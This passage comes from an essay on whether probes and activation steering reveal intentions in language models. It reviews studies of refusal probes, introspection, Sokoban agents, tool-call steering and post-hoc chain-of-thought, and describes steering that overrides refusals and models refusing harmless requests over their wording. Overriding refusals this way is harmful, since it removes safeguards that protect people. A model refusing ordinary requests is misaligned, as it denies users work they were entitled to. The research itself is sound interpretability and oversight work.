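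These results are evidence against an intention to decline, at least in Qwen. The lower layers still held everything the model had computed from the question, and the model could use this for every later word. If it had intended to decline, it should usually still have refused after a different first word, just as someone who has decided to turn down an invitation can do so whether she begins with "I'm afraid" or "Thank you". Most of the time it made up an answer instead. The probe mainly detected a strong tendency to begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and whether Qwen declined depended largely on how the sentence continued.

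The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In Gemma, pushes smaller than the activation turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions. A much larger push turned 87% into refusals, but pushes of that size can disrupt the model in other ways. Llama gave only 12 wrong answers about recent events, too few for a clear result.

A probe's accuracy was also a poor guide to how much pushing along its direction changed the output. Kazei fitted a second probe to Qwen's activations just before the model rescales them for its output. This probe separated refusals from wrong answers almost as well as the original, at 88.9% against 89.4%. But at the same strength, pushing along its direction changed the first word to a refusal opening in 41% of cases, against 92% for the original.

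### Reports that the input can explain

Models' reports about their own states, like probes, should be compared with an observer who sees only the input. If a model can accurately report something about its activations, it may seem to have what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing its own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: you can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself eat.

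*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues had found apparent evidence of such access. Ji-An's team gave a model short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. They sorted the descriptions into two groups by the model's activations, for instance by their position along the direction in which the activations varied most. Then they showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was well above chance, although the team hadn't told it what the labels meant.

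Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the same labels using only the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. They averaged these vectors over the whole description, so the classifiers couldn't use word order. The classifiers did at least as well as the model, so the words were enough to predict the labels even though the labels came from the activations.

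In a second control, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels of the descriptions before training a probe, so the labels no longer depended on the meaning of the text and the probe learned an arbitrary direction in the activations. A model that could inspect its activations should be able to report where they lie along this direction as well as along any other. But Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

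They found the same pattern in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. The prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome, and the model has to predict how strongly its activations favour each answer. A classifier given only the input embeddings for "France" and "Rome", without the misleading prompt, predicted this at least as accurately as the models did. On Gemma-3-27B, it sorted the strength of the true answer into three levels with 57% accuracy, against 48% for the model itself.

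These controls show that the experiments provide no evidence of privileged access, because a simple observer of the input could do as well. Models may still have such access. Since a classifier on averaged embeddings is a weak observer, this result is stronger than a failure to beat a sophisticated one would have been.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested a strong observer by asking an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their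 descriptions often mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

This doesn't undermine Kazei's probes directly, because a probe trained on a single behaviour can use information that a general description omits. The same tools have also helped agents uncover behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

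### Whether an intention has to be hard to predict

One might argue that a state counts as an intention only if it allows better predictions than the prompt does. If an experienced observer can tell from the prompt that the model will refuse, then the request and the model's habits seem to explain the refusal, and mentioning a decision adds nothing to the explanation.

The trouble with this argument is that people's intentions are often easy to predict, as Maggie's was for the gambler who had bribed her. A man who has eaten porridge every morning for twenty years intends to have it tomorrow, and his wife can predict that as well as any brain scan could. Good reasons could make a model just as predictable. If it declined every request for a stranger's address because of the risk to the stranger, an observer who saw only the prompts could predict its refusals perfectly. It would be odd to conclude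 from the consistency of its reasons that the model did not intend to decline.

But there are other grounds for thinking that the man intends to have porridge. He can say why he likes it, and if the oats ran out he would buy more. A researcher whose only evidence is a probe's score has no such grounds. If an input-only baseline does just as well, the score gives her no reason to think that the probe has found anything beyond the topic or wording of the prompt. So the probe's accuracy counts as evidence of an intention only if the probe beats the observer, though a model could have an intention even if the probe does not. Where the model is too predictable for the comparison to work, as Llama was on ConfabQA, she can look for harder prompts or rely on interventions instead.

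### What else can beat the observer

If the probe clearly outperforms a strong observer, that supports one of the conditions that an intention inside a model should meet. It suggests that the state carries something the model has computed, not just a trace of the prompt. In the example of the two switches, the activation is useful because the model has already compared them.

However, many things work out results without intending anything. Someone who reads a pocket calculator's memory just before the result appears on the screen can predict that result better than any observer who sees the keys but can't do long multiplication. The number in the memory also causes the number on the screen, but nobody would say that the calculator intends to display 56,088. Similarly, Qwen could work out its opening word without intending to refuse.

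States with no obvious connection to a decision could also help predict it. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Geiping points out that the text doesn't show this routing. A record of it might well improve a forecast of the model's refusals, but that wouldn't make the routing an intention to refuse.

Having information that the input lacks isn't enough for self-monitoring either. Singh and colleagues show this using Jack Lindsey's experiment, which asks models whether a researcher has injected a concept into their activations. The prompt doesn't reveal the answer, so a model needs internal information to succeed. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections, and they still couldn't distinguish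 injections from altered prompts when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. The models may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

An accurate report can also come from a different process than the one that produces the behaviour. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose products for fictional characters according to hidden preferences, and later asked it to state those preferences. They distinguish reports that are merely accurate from reports that arise from the process they describe. A merely accurate report would allow good predictions even if it did not influence the choice or share a cause with it.

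The likelihood ratio shows why outperforming the observer isn't enough to support the claim that the model intends to decline. In the illustrative example, the ratio of 4 compares how often the flag appears before refusals with how often it appears before answers. Supporting the claim about intention would require a different ratio, comparing how often the flag appears when the model declines intentionally with how often it appears when the model declines without any intention. If the flag is equally common in both cases, this second ratio is 1, however far the probe outperforms the observer. Researchers can't calculate this ratio from the probe's training labels, which record only whether the model declined.

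## Testing whether the state produces the action

Researchers can also change the state that a probe has found and see what the model does next. Cognitivists need this test because most of them think that an intention helps to make itself true, whereas a forecast can be accurate without influencing what it predicts. Suppose a bookmaker hears about Maggie's bribe and writes "Fitzgerald falls in the third" in his notebook. The entry comes true, but she would have gone down whatever he had written. If changing the state behind a probe's score never changes whether the model declines, that state likewise predicts the action without helping to produce it.

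### Predictive and causal probes

A probe is predictive if its score helps forecast what the model will do. It is causal if changing the activation along the probe's direction changes the behaviour to match the new score. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a "causally represented" plan similarly. A simple model, such as a linear probe, must be able to extract the plan from the network's state, and when researchers edit that state, the network's later actions must still match what the probe extracts.

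Many predictive probes are not causal, because they rely on correlations that the model does not use. One way to check whether the model uses a feature is to remove it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction that carried a feature, removed that direction from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

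Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used deletion to test a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They first broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that recur across many texts. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6% and mostly affected the probe's own score, while deleting random features flipped 1%. The probe's weights were a poor guide to which features the model also relied on, so Tiwari and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether a probe is causal without intervening on the model.

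### How to steer a model

The usual intervention is steering. Researchers run the model on a prompt, stop at the layer and position that the probe uses, and replace the activation h with

h′ = h + αw.

Here w is the probe's list of weights, and α sets the size and sign of the push. The model then continues its computation from h′ instead of h. The push changes the probe's weighted sum by α‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example, h was (2, −1, 0.5) and w was (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), so ‖w‖² is 0.89. With α = −3, h′ is (−0.4, −1.9, 1.7), the total falls from 0.6 to −2.07, and the probe's probability of refusal falls from 0.65 to about 0.11.

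That fall follows from the arithmetic and would happen even if the model made no use of w. Researchers therefore need to check whether the model now answers the request. They can take a set of prompts that the model normally declines, push it away from refusal on each one, and count how many it answers at each value of α. They can then push the model toward refusal on prompts it normally answers. If w matters to the decision, larger pushes should change more of its decisions, and the replies should still make sense at some of the push sizes that work.

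The count means little without controls. The simplest control is to push by the same amount in a random direction, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. This is a weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every direction the model uses. A stricter control is a direction the model uses for an unrelated decision, such as whether the reply will contain bullet points. If pushing along that direction also turned refusals into answers, the first result would be little evidence about refusing in particular.

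*SteerCheck* (2026) describes two more controls. One picks random directions from among the eight along which the activations vary most. The other rebuilds the steering direction from the same pairs of examples, but randomly chooses which example in each pair to label as showing the behaviour. Shuffling the labels keeps everything about the method except the link to the behaviour, although a shuffled direction can still resemble the real one by chance.

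*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that steering directions learned from examples had an average effect of 0.124 on its measure of behaviour. The effect was near zero for three kinds of control: random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The paper adds that a direction can outperform all three controls without being the only mechanism behind the behaviour.

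Steering shows what a state can do when researchers strengthen or weaken it, which is slightly different from what it does in an ordinary run. Deleting the state comes closer to showing what it ordinarily does. So does patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one run into another, using only values the model itself produced.

### How steering can mislead

A large push can damage the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering a model towards various traits with asking for them in the prompt. Replies scored about 88 for coherence with prompting but 49.3 with steering, and steered replies were more often repetitive or irrelevant. In the address example, nonsense is not a refusal, so a researcher who only counted refusals would count it as a success. She should count replies that try to give an address, and check that the model can still do other things.

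A push in the last layers can also succeed by raising the score of a single word. If u is the vector of output weights for a token, a push of αw at the last layer adds α(u·w) to that token's score, ignoring a rescaling step. If w points towards "Sorry", a large enough push will make the model begin with "Sorry" regardless of the rest of its computation. Kazei's steering of Qwen seems to have worked this way.

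Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because steering may favour a label such as "A" instead of the answer it stands for. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering with random directions of equal length and varied how the answers were coded. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original coding and about zero when the coding was reversed. It was 5.49 when the model gave its answer directly, so steering probably did more than favour a label. A test with only the original coding could not have shown this.

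A push that does nothing is also hard to interpret, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on the model Chameleon-7B was informative throughout the first 16 layers, but pushing along its direction had by far its clearest effect at one of them. In part of another model, BAGEL, a probe worked at some layers, but pushing along its direction had no effect.

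### Writing a new route into a Sokoban agent

Some of the clearest steering experiments use a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in simulator for looking ahead. Its network has three layers, each of which keeps a separate list of numbers for every square of the grid. The network updates all of these lists three times before every move.

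They trained two kinds of linear probe on these numbers. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

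To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares of the short route, and added the direction for the correct first move to the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent went the long way and solved the puzzle, so an agent that the intervention had merely damaged would have failed. They used 200 puzzles for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box. For comparison, they repeated the tests with directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

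| Edited route | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own | Untrained | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Untrained | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The effects are large, but the untrained probes succeeded surprisingly often. Disturbing the squares of the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The success rate for the agent's own route also varied greatly between untrained probes, with a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points. The result for box routes at the first layer is the least convincing, because the trained probes' lead is smallest there.

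Two further results make it hard to explain the effects as mere disturbance. After the edit, the arrows also changed on squares the researchers had not touched, and joined up into the long route. In another 200 puzzles, the agent normally blocks a corridor with its first push and always fails, but it solves most of them when given a few extra steps to compute before moving. Editing its route let it solve puzzles of this kind without the extra steps, which random damage would rarely do.

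The push succeeded less often when α was too small to change the route, or large enough to produce activations unlike any the network normally has. Where the push was applied also mattered. In the corridor puzzles, editing only the box's route at the second layer worked no better than a random push, while editing only the agent's route there worked very well. A researcher who had edited only the box's route might have concluded that the second layer was irrelevant.

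### Accurate probes with little effect

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study tested an agent of the same design on hard puzzles from a standard collection, and most of their probes failed the causal test. Their edits were also more precise. Bush's team always added the full weight vector, but they made the smallest change that brought the probe's weighted sum up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + w · max(0, α − w·h) / ‖w‖².

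The researchers left the sum unchanged if it was already at α or above, set the sums for the competing directions to zero, and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe predicts. It combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
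|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction but has slightly less effect, so a more accurate probe doesn't always have more influence. The best-case column needs some caution because, for each case, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. They had a good reason, since the agent tended to resist edits that would have ruined the puzzle, but three attempts also make a chance success more likely.

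When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually dropped an inefficient route and found a better one. Someone whose plan has stopped making sense should do the same, so a failed edit is not always evidence that the state had no effect on the action. However, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network may simply have malfunctioned, because they edited only one square at a time and left contradictory information on the others.

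Edits to the agent's own route also had very different success rates, over 90% in one study and at most 21% in the other. The tests differed a great deal. Bush's team used purpose-built puzzles with an obvious alternative and edited the whole short route at every step, while the other team edited single squares in difficult puzzles. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found another reason. The numbers that record the agent's own path affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the earlier test had included moves where it was pushing one.

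The follow-up edited individual parts of the network that seemed to hold the plan, without using probes. Success rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's movements and from 82.5% to 86.3% for the boxes'. Resetting these parts at each step, so that they couldn't carry a plan forward, cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Resetting the parts that didn't seem to hold a plan cut it by 10.5%, although there were fewer of them. This is good evidence that editing the plan can change what the agent does, and that the agent normally relies on the plan.

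The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing the parts that represent only the next move. These parts come just before the output and do not represent where a box will end up, so they are less like an intention to solve the puzzle than the representations of longer routes are. How strongly a state affects behaviour is therefore a poor measure of how much it resembles an intention.

### Changing which tool a model calls

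Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried steering on language models. Other researchers have steered whether a model calls a tool at all, but this study steered which one it calls. The prompt lists 15 invented tools, such as one for weather and one for translation, and ends with the opening of a tool call, so that the model's next words are a tool's name. For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two example requests. The steering direction from tool a to tool b is the difference between the two averages:

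d = h̄_b − h̄_a.

The researchers added 0.7 times this difference once, at the last prompt token, and let the model write the rest normally. They tested all 210 ordered pairs of the fifteen tools, each on a request they had not used to compute the averages. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs. In layer-by-layer tests on three of the models, adding random vectors of equal length led to the intended tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

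The same averages predicted which tool a request needed, but a text encoder given only the request predicted it about as well. The activations therefore added little or no accuracy, yet changing them changed the tool call. Both results would be expected if the choice of tool follows plainly from the request. A probe can still have found a state that produces the action even if it predicts no better than an observer given only the request.

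These main results come from steering at the last layer, where steering might only make the first word of the tool's name more likely. This was a problem for four of the tools, whose names all begin with "get". When the researchers steered a weather request towards get_news, they raised the score of "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and it still wrote get_weather. None of the eight models switched between any two of these four tools.

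Wu and colleagues compared their steering direction with an "output direction", built from the output weights of the tools' names, which only favours one name over another. They also removed the steering direction's component along the output direction and rescaled the remainder to the original length. The table gives the number of switches out of 210, using a version of the list in which every name starts with a different token. For each model, the middle layer is the one where the steering direction had its largest lead over the output direction.

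| Model and layer | Steering direction | Steering direction without the output part | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, middle | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last | 187 | 1 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B, middle | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last | 188 | 2 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | 165 | 1 | 210 |

At the last layer, the output direction works every time, and the steering direction does almost nothing once its output part is removed. The main figures of 56–78% could therefore come from steering that only makes the model more likely to produce a particular word. In the middle layers, the steering direction works better than the output direction and keeps most of its effect without the output part. Something in those layers influences the choice of tool before the model has turned that choice into a word. The researchers picked these layers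 by looking at the results, which favors the steering direction in the comparison, but it also worked better than the output direction in the same layers on requests they had not used to pick them.

Patching supports the same conclusion using activation differences that arise in the models' ordinary runs. The researchers took two requests that called for different tools and copied the difference between their activations from one run into the other. In layers where copying the whole difference had a substantial effect, copying only the part along the steering direction produced 30–84% of that effect. The direction is clearly involved in the models' ordinary choices, but the rest of the activation also contributes.

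It is less clear what the direction represents. In ToolBench, a collection of real tools grouped by subject, steering usually moved the call to the right subject but reached the right tool in only about a third of cases. A direction built from the averages for whole subjects succeeded and failed in exactly the same cases. Steering may have worked there by changing what the request seemed to be about. But steering also switched 52% of calls on Gemma and 44% on Qwen in a set of airline tools that all share one subject, so a change of subject can't be the whole explanation. Steering failed to turn send_email into send_message in every trial.

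When a switch succeeded, some models also adapted the details of the call. For example, when the researchers asked Gemma for the weather in Tokyo and steered it towards the search tool, it searched for "weather in Tokyo". Supplying the new tool's name without steering had a similar effect, so the adaptation may not show that the model was choosing a suitable means to a new end. Some adaptations also made little sense. When the researchers steered a request to translate "hello" into French towards the calculator, Gemma called the calculator with the expression translate('hello', 'fr').

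### Causes that are not intentions

The physiologist who learned to forecast sneezes could also pass the steering test. If she stimulated the nerves in the pattern she had recorded, the person would sneeze. Stronger stimulation would work more often, up to a point, and stimulating an unrelated nerve would do nothing. She would have found a cause of sneezing, but nobody would call it an intention to sneeze. A state must affect behaviour to be an intention, but that isn't enough, because reflexes affect behaviour too.

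Even a belief about one's own future can cause what it predicts without being an intention. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* uses the case of an insomniac who is kept awake by his belief that he won't get to sleep. If someone could weaken the belief, he might fall asleep, so it would pass a steering test. But he doesn't intend to stay awake, and Velleman excludes such cases by requiring that the belief be motivated by a desire for it to come true. Steering can't test for this motivation, because it changes what follows from the state and doesn't show why the state was there.

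A state can also cause an action without being the decision to act, by changing something that comes before the decision. If a waiter mishears "tea" as "coffee", correcting him would change what he brings, but what he heard is not his decision to bring it. Similarly, steering a language model to treat a request for a home address as a request for a restaurant's address will turn a refusal into an answer, although it only changes how the model interprets the question. To reduce the risk of mistaking this for a change in the decision itself, researchers can compare requests on the same subject, as Wu's team did with the airline tools, or ask the steered model to summarise the request and check whether it still does so correctly.

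How far an intervention's effects spread is more informative than whether the action changes. Stimulating a nerve produces only a sneeze, whereas someone who changes her mind about going to Paris will also cancel her hotel and stop looking for someone to feed the cat. The Sokoban agent's response was a little like a change of mind, because a change to a few squares led it to rebuild the rest of the route and follow it to the end. Forcing a new first word on Qwen had no such wider effects. A researcher studying refusals could steer a model at the start of a long task and check whether its later steps, including those the steering did not directly affect, fit the new course.

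Even the Sokoban routes may not meet a cognitivist's requirements. When Bush's team removed the agent from the board, the network still worked out routes from the boxes to the targets. On an ordinary board, these routes guide what the agent does, but they could represent a solution to the puzzle without representing that the agent itself will carry it out.

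## Testing whether the state is a belief about the model's own action

According to cognitivists, the Sokoban agent intends to push a box only if it believes that it will push the box, so representing a route for the box is not enough. In the address example, the model might likewise represent only that the request concerns a private person or that answering could harm someone. Either state could reliably precede a refusal and help cause it, so a probe that detected it could predict refusals well and pass a steering test. To show that a probe detects "I will decline", researchers need cases in which a belief about the request and a belief about the action would produce different probe scores.

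### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Language models often write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer is sometimes settled before it writes any of this reasoning. They asked five models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone), whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

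Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation at the colon. The researchers computed the probe's direction by subtracting the average activation before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers. They randomly assigned "yes" and "no" to options A and B so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting which letter the model would write. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe for each model and task.

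| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues suggest that models work out those answers while they write. This explanation fits Gemma 2 9B, because reasoning raised its accuracy on these questions from 65% to 90% but made almost no difference on anachronisms. But Gemma 2 2B's probe had the lowest score in the table, even though reasoning didn't help that model with logical deduction at all. The model got only 62% of these questions right, so its answers may often have been close to guesses, which a probe can't predict before the model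 makes them.

When the researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the model changed its answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead used similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, models changed 52–78% of their answers about anachronisms. So the models seldom needed the reasoning to reach their answers, but bad reasoning could change those answers. This is compatible with an intention, because people can be talked out of what they intend to do.

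Next, Cox and colleagues steered the models along the probe's direction on questions they had answered correctly. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than pushes of equal length at right angles to that direction. In the smaller models, the right-angled pushes also flipped many answers, up to about half, the rate expected from a damaged model guessing between two options. The researchers applied the push at every token the model wrote, including the final answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may therefore come from favouring certain words at the end rather than from changing something the model had settled beforehand.

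Some steered models invented a premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct premises and drew the wrong conclusion, as when a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show intact reasoning, since the model had to produce falsehoods that fitted the answer. But when they used a language model to judge 200 steered responses, it put 47 in the first group and 40 in the second. More than half, 108, had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

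The results were weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its probes scored much lower on every task except anachronisms, where they scored above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with the orthogonal pushes, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that such models rely more on what they write in the chain of thought, but this is still a guess because they tested only one reasoning model and one method of steering.

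### "Implausible" or "my answer is no"

Cox and colleagues think it unlikely that their probes detect anything like "my answer is A". They suggest that the probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer when active in the context of a particular question. To check, they applied the model's output weights to each probe direction to see which words it would make more likely. These included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" and "unacceptable" for social questions. Many of the other results were meaningless fragments, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

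They are still willing to call such a concept a "pre-committed answer" if an observer could infer the answer from it. Cognitivists should not accept this. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty will probably vote to convict, but her belief is about the defendant, not about her vote. If someone bribes her, she may vote to acquit and still believe he is guilty.

The probes seem to have tracked the models' own judgments and not just the facts. Gemma 2 2B got only 77% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that perfectly detected real anachronisms could hardly have predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997. But the experiment can't show whether the probes detected a judgment about the sentence or a belief about the coming answer. The options were worded like "No, the sentence is implausible", so a model that answered honestly said "no" exactly when it judged the sentence implausible.

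Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a rival interpretation in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that directions researchers label "correct" or "safe" actually track how likely the model is to give each answer. In one test, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one the model was more likely to give. Because both answers were wrong, the probes learned nothing about correctness from these pairs. Yet on new science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored the correct answer highest 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline that used the average probability of the answer's tokens.

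In another test, they trained probes to pick correct answers, using only questions where the model preferred a wrong one. On new questions, these probes did worse than the baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Steering Gemma-3-4B produced a similar pattern. A direction built to favour correct answers helped both correct and wrong answers most on the questions where the model already preferred them.

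If this interpretation also holds for Cox and colleagues' probes, those probes come closer to what cognitivists need, because the likelihood of giving an answer is a fact about the model's behaviour. However, these tests mostly used activations at the end of an answer the researchers had supplied. Yu and colleagues also probed at the end of the question, but only for how concentrated the model's answers would be, measured by summing the squares of the answers' probabilities. A model that gives one of two answers 90% of the time scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and one that is evenly split scores 0.5. Given two questions, the probes correctly identified the one with the more concentrated answers 63–78% of the time.

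This might help researchers measure the commitment that Williams found lacking in his examples, but it doesn't show which answer the model will give. Assigning a high probability to an answer also isn't the same as believing that one will give it, just as assigning a high probability to a comma isn't the same as intending to write one.

### Needing a tool and calling one

Sometimes the training labels concern something other than the action. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool. Their tasks included naming the capital of France, multiplying numbers in the trillions, and answering questions about invented events. They had each model answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Probes on activations from the end of the prompt predicted this label on 2,250 new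 tasks, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

The models often called tools they didn't need. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Qwen3-1.7B made 864. Anyone who took the probe for a detector of intended calls would have badly underestimated the number of calls on these tasks. But when the researchers told the Llama models to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the models wrote that they would call one but hardly ever produced a valid call.

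Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need a tool but fail to act on this knowledge. The researchers used the probe to choose the first sentence of the reply, for example "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points, so the models had not been fully using information present in their activations.

Although this information is about the model itself, it describes an ability rather than an intention. "I would fail at this without a calculator" doesn't imply a plan to use one, just as a man may know that he can't assemble a wardrobe without the instructions and still not plan to read them.

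### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

For refusals, a belief about the action is most easily confused with a judgement about the request. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmless requests that a model refused and harmful requests that it granted. Models may refuse a harmless request because of its wording, for instance if someone asks how to "kill" the lights in a room.

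The researchers compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after markers that chat software adds when the user has finished. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which average was closer to the activations for the misjudged requests.

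At the end of the request, the activations for harmless requests that the model refused were closer to those for other harmless requests, and the activations for harmful requests that it granted were closer to those for other harmful requests. This pattern reversed at the end of the prompt, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers. The activations therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the end of the request and mainly refusal at the end of the prompt. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also quite different, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles).

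Steering a model along either direction could make it refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction led to refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. To tell their effects apart, Zhao and colleagues described a harmless request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so the right reply without steering was "No". Qwen2 began to reply "Certainly" when steered along the harmfulness direction, but generally still replied "No" when steered along the refusal direction.

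This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction carries a judgement about the request. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries a decision to refuse, because a model that says "No" when asked whether something is harmful isn't refusing anything. A direction that only made words typical of refusals more likely would have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction mainly carries surface-level cues, and Kazei's probe similarly detected the phrase that Qwen3 used to open its refusals.

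A probe at the end of the prompt is therefore less likely than one a few tokens earlier to have detected only a judgement that the request is harmful. But the model still may not represent that it will decline.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a state inside a language model should meet to count as a belief. They had in mind beliefs about whether statements such as "Paris is in France" are true. The last column of the table adapts their standards to beliefs about the model's own future actions.

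| Standard | For a belief about the world | For a belief about the model's own action |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer | It matches what the model goes on to do, even when the topic of the prompt suggests otherwise |
| Coherence | It fits the model's beliefs about rephrased, negated and combined statements | A high score for "I will decline" goes with a low score for "I will give the address" |
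| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects | Researchers can read it in the same way for declining, searching the web and answering "no" |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to write | The model relies on it to plan other steps and to say what it will do, as well as to act |

A state can meet each standard to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. But accuracy alone is a poor test of belief. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that had seemed to detect whether a model believed a sentence. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% once the set included sentences with "not" in them. A probe can also be accurate because it tracks another property that coincides with truth in the dataset,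 such as being widely believed.

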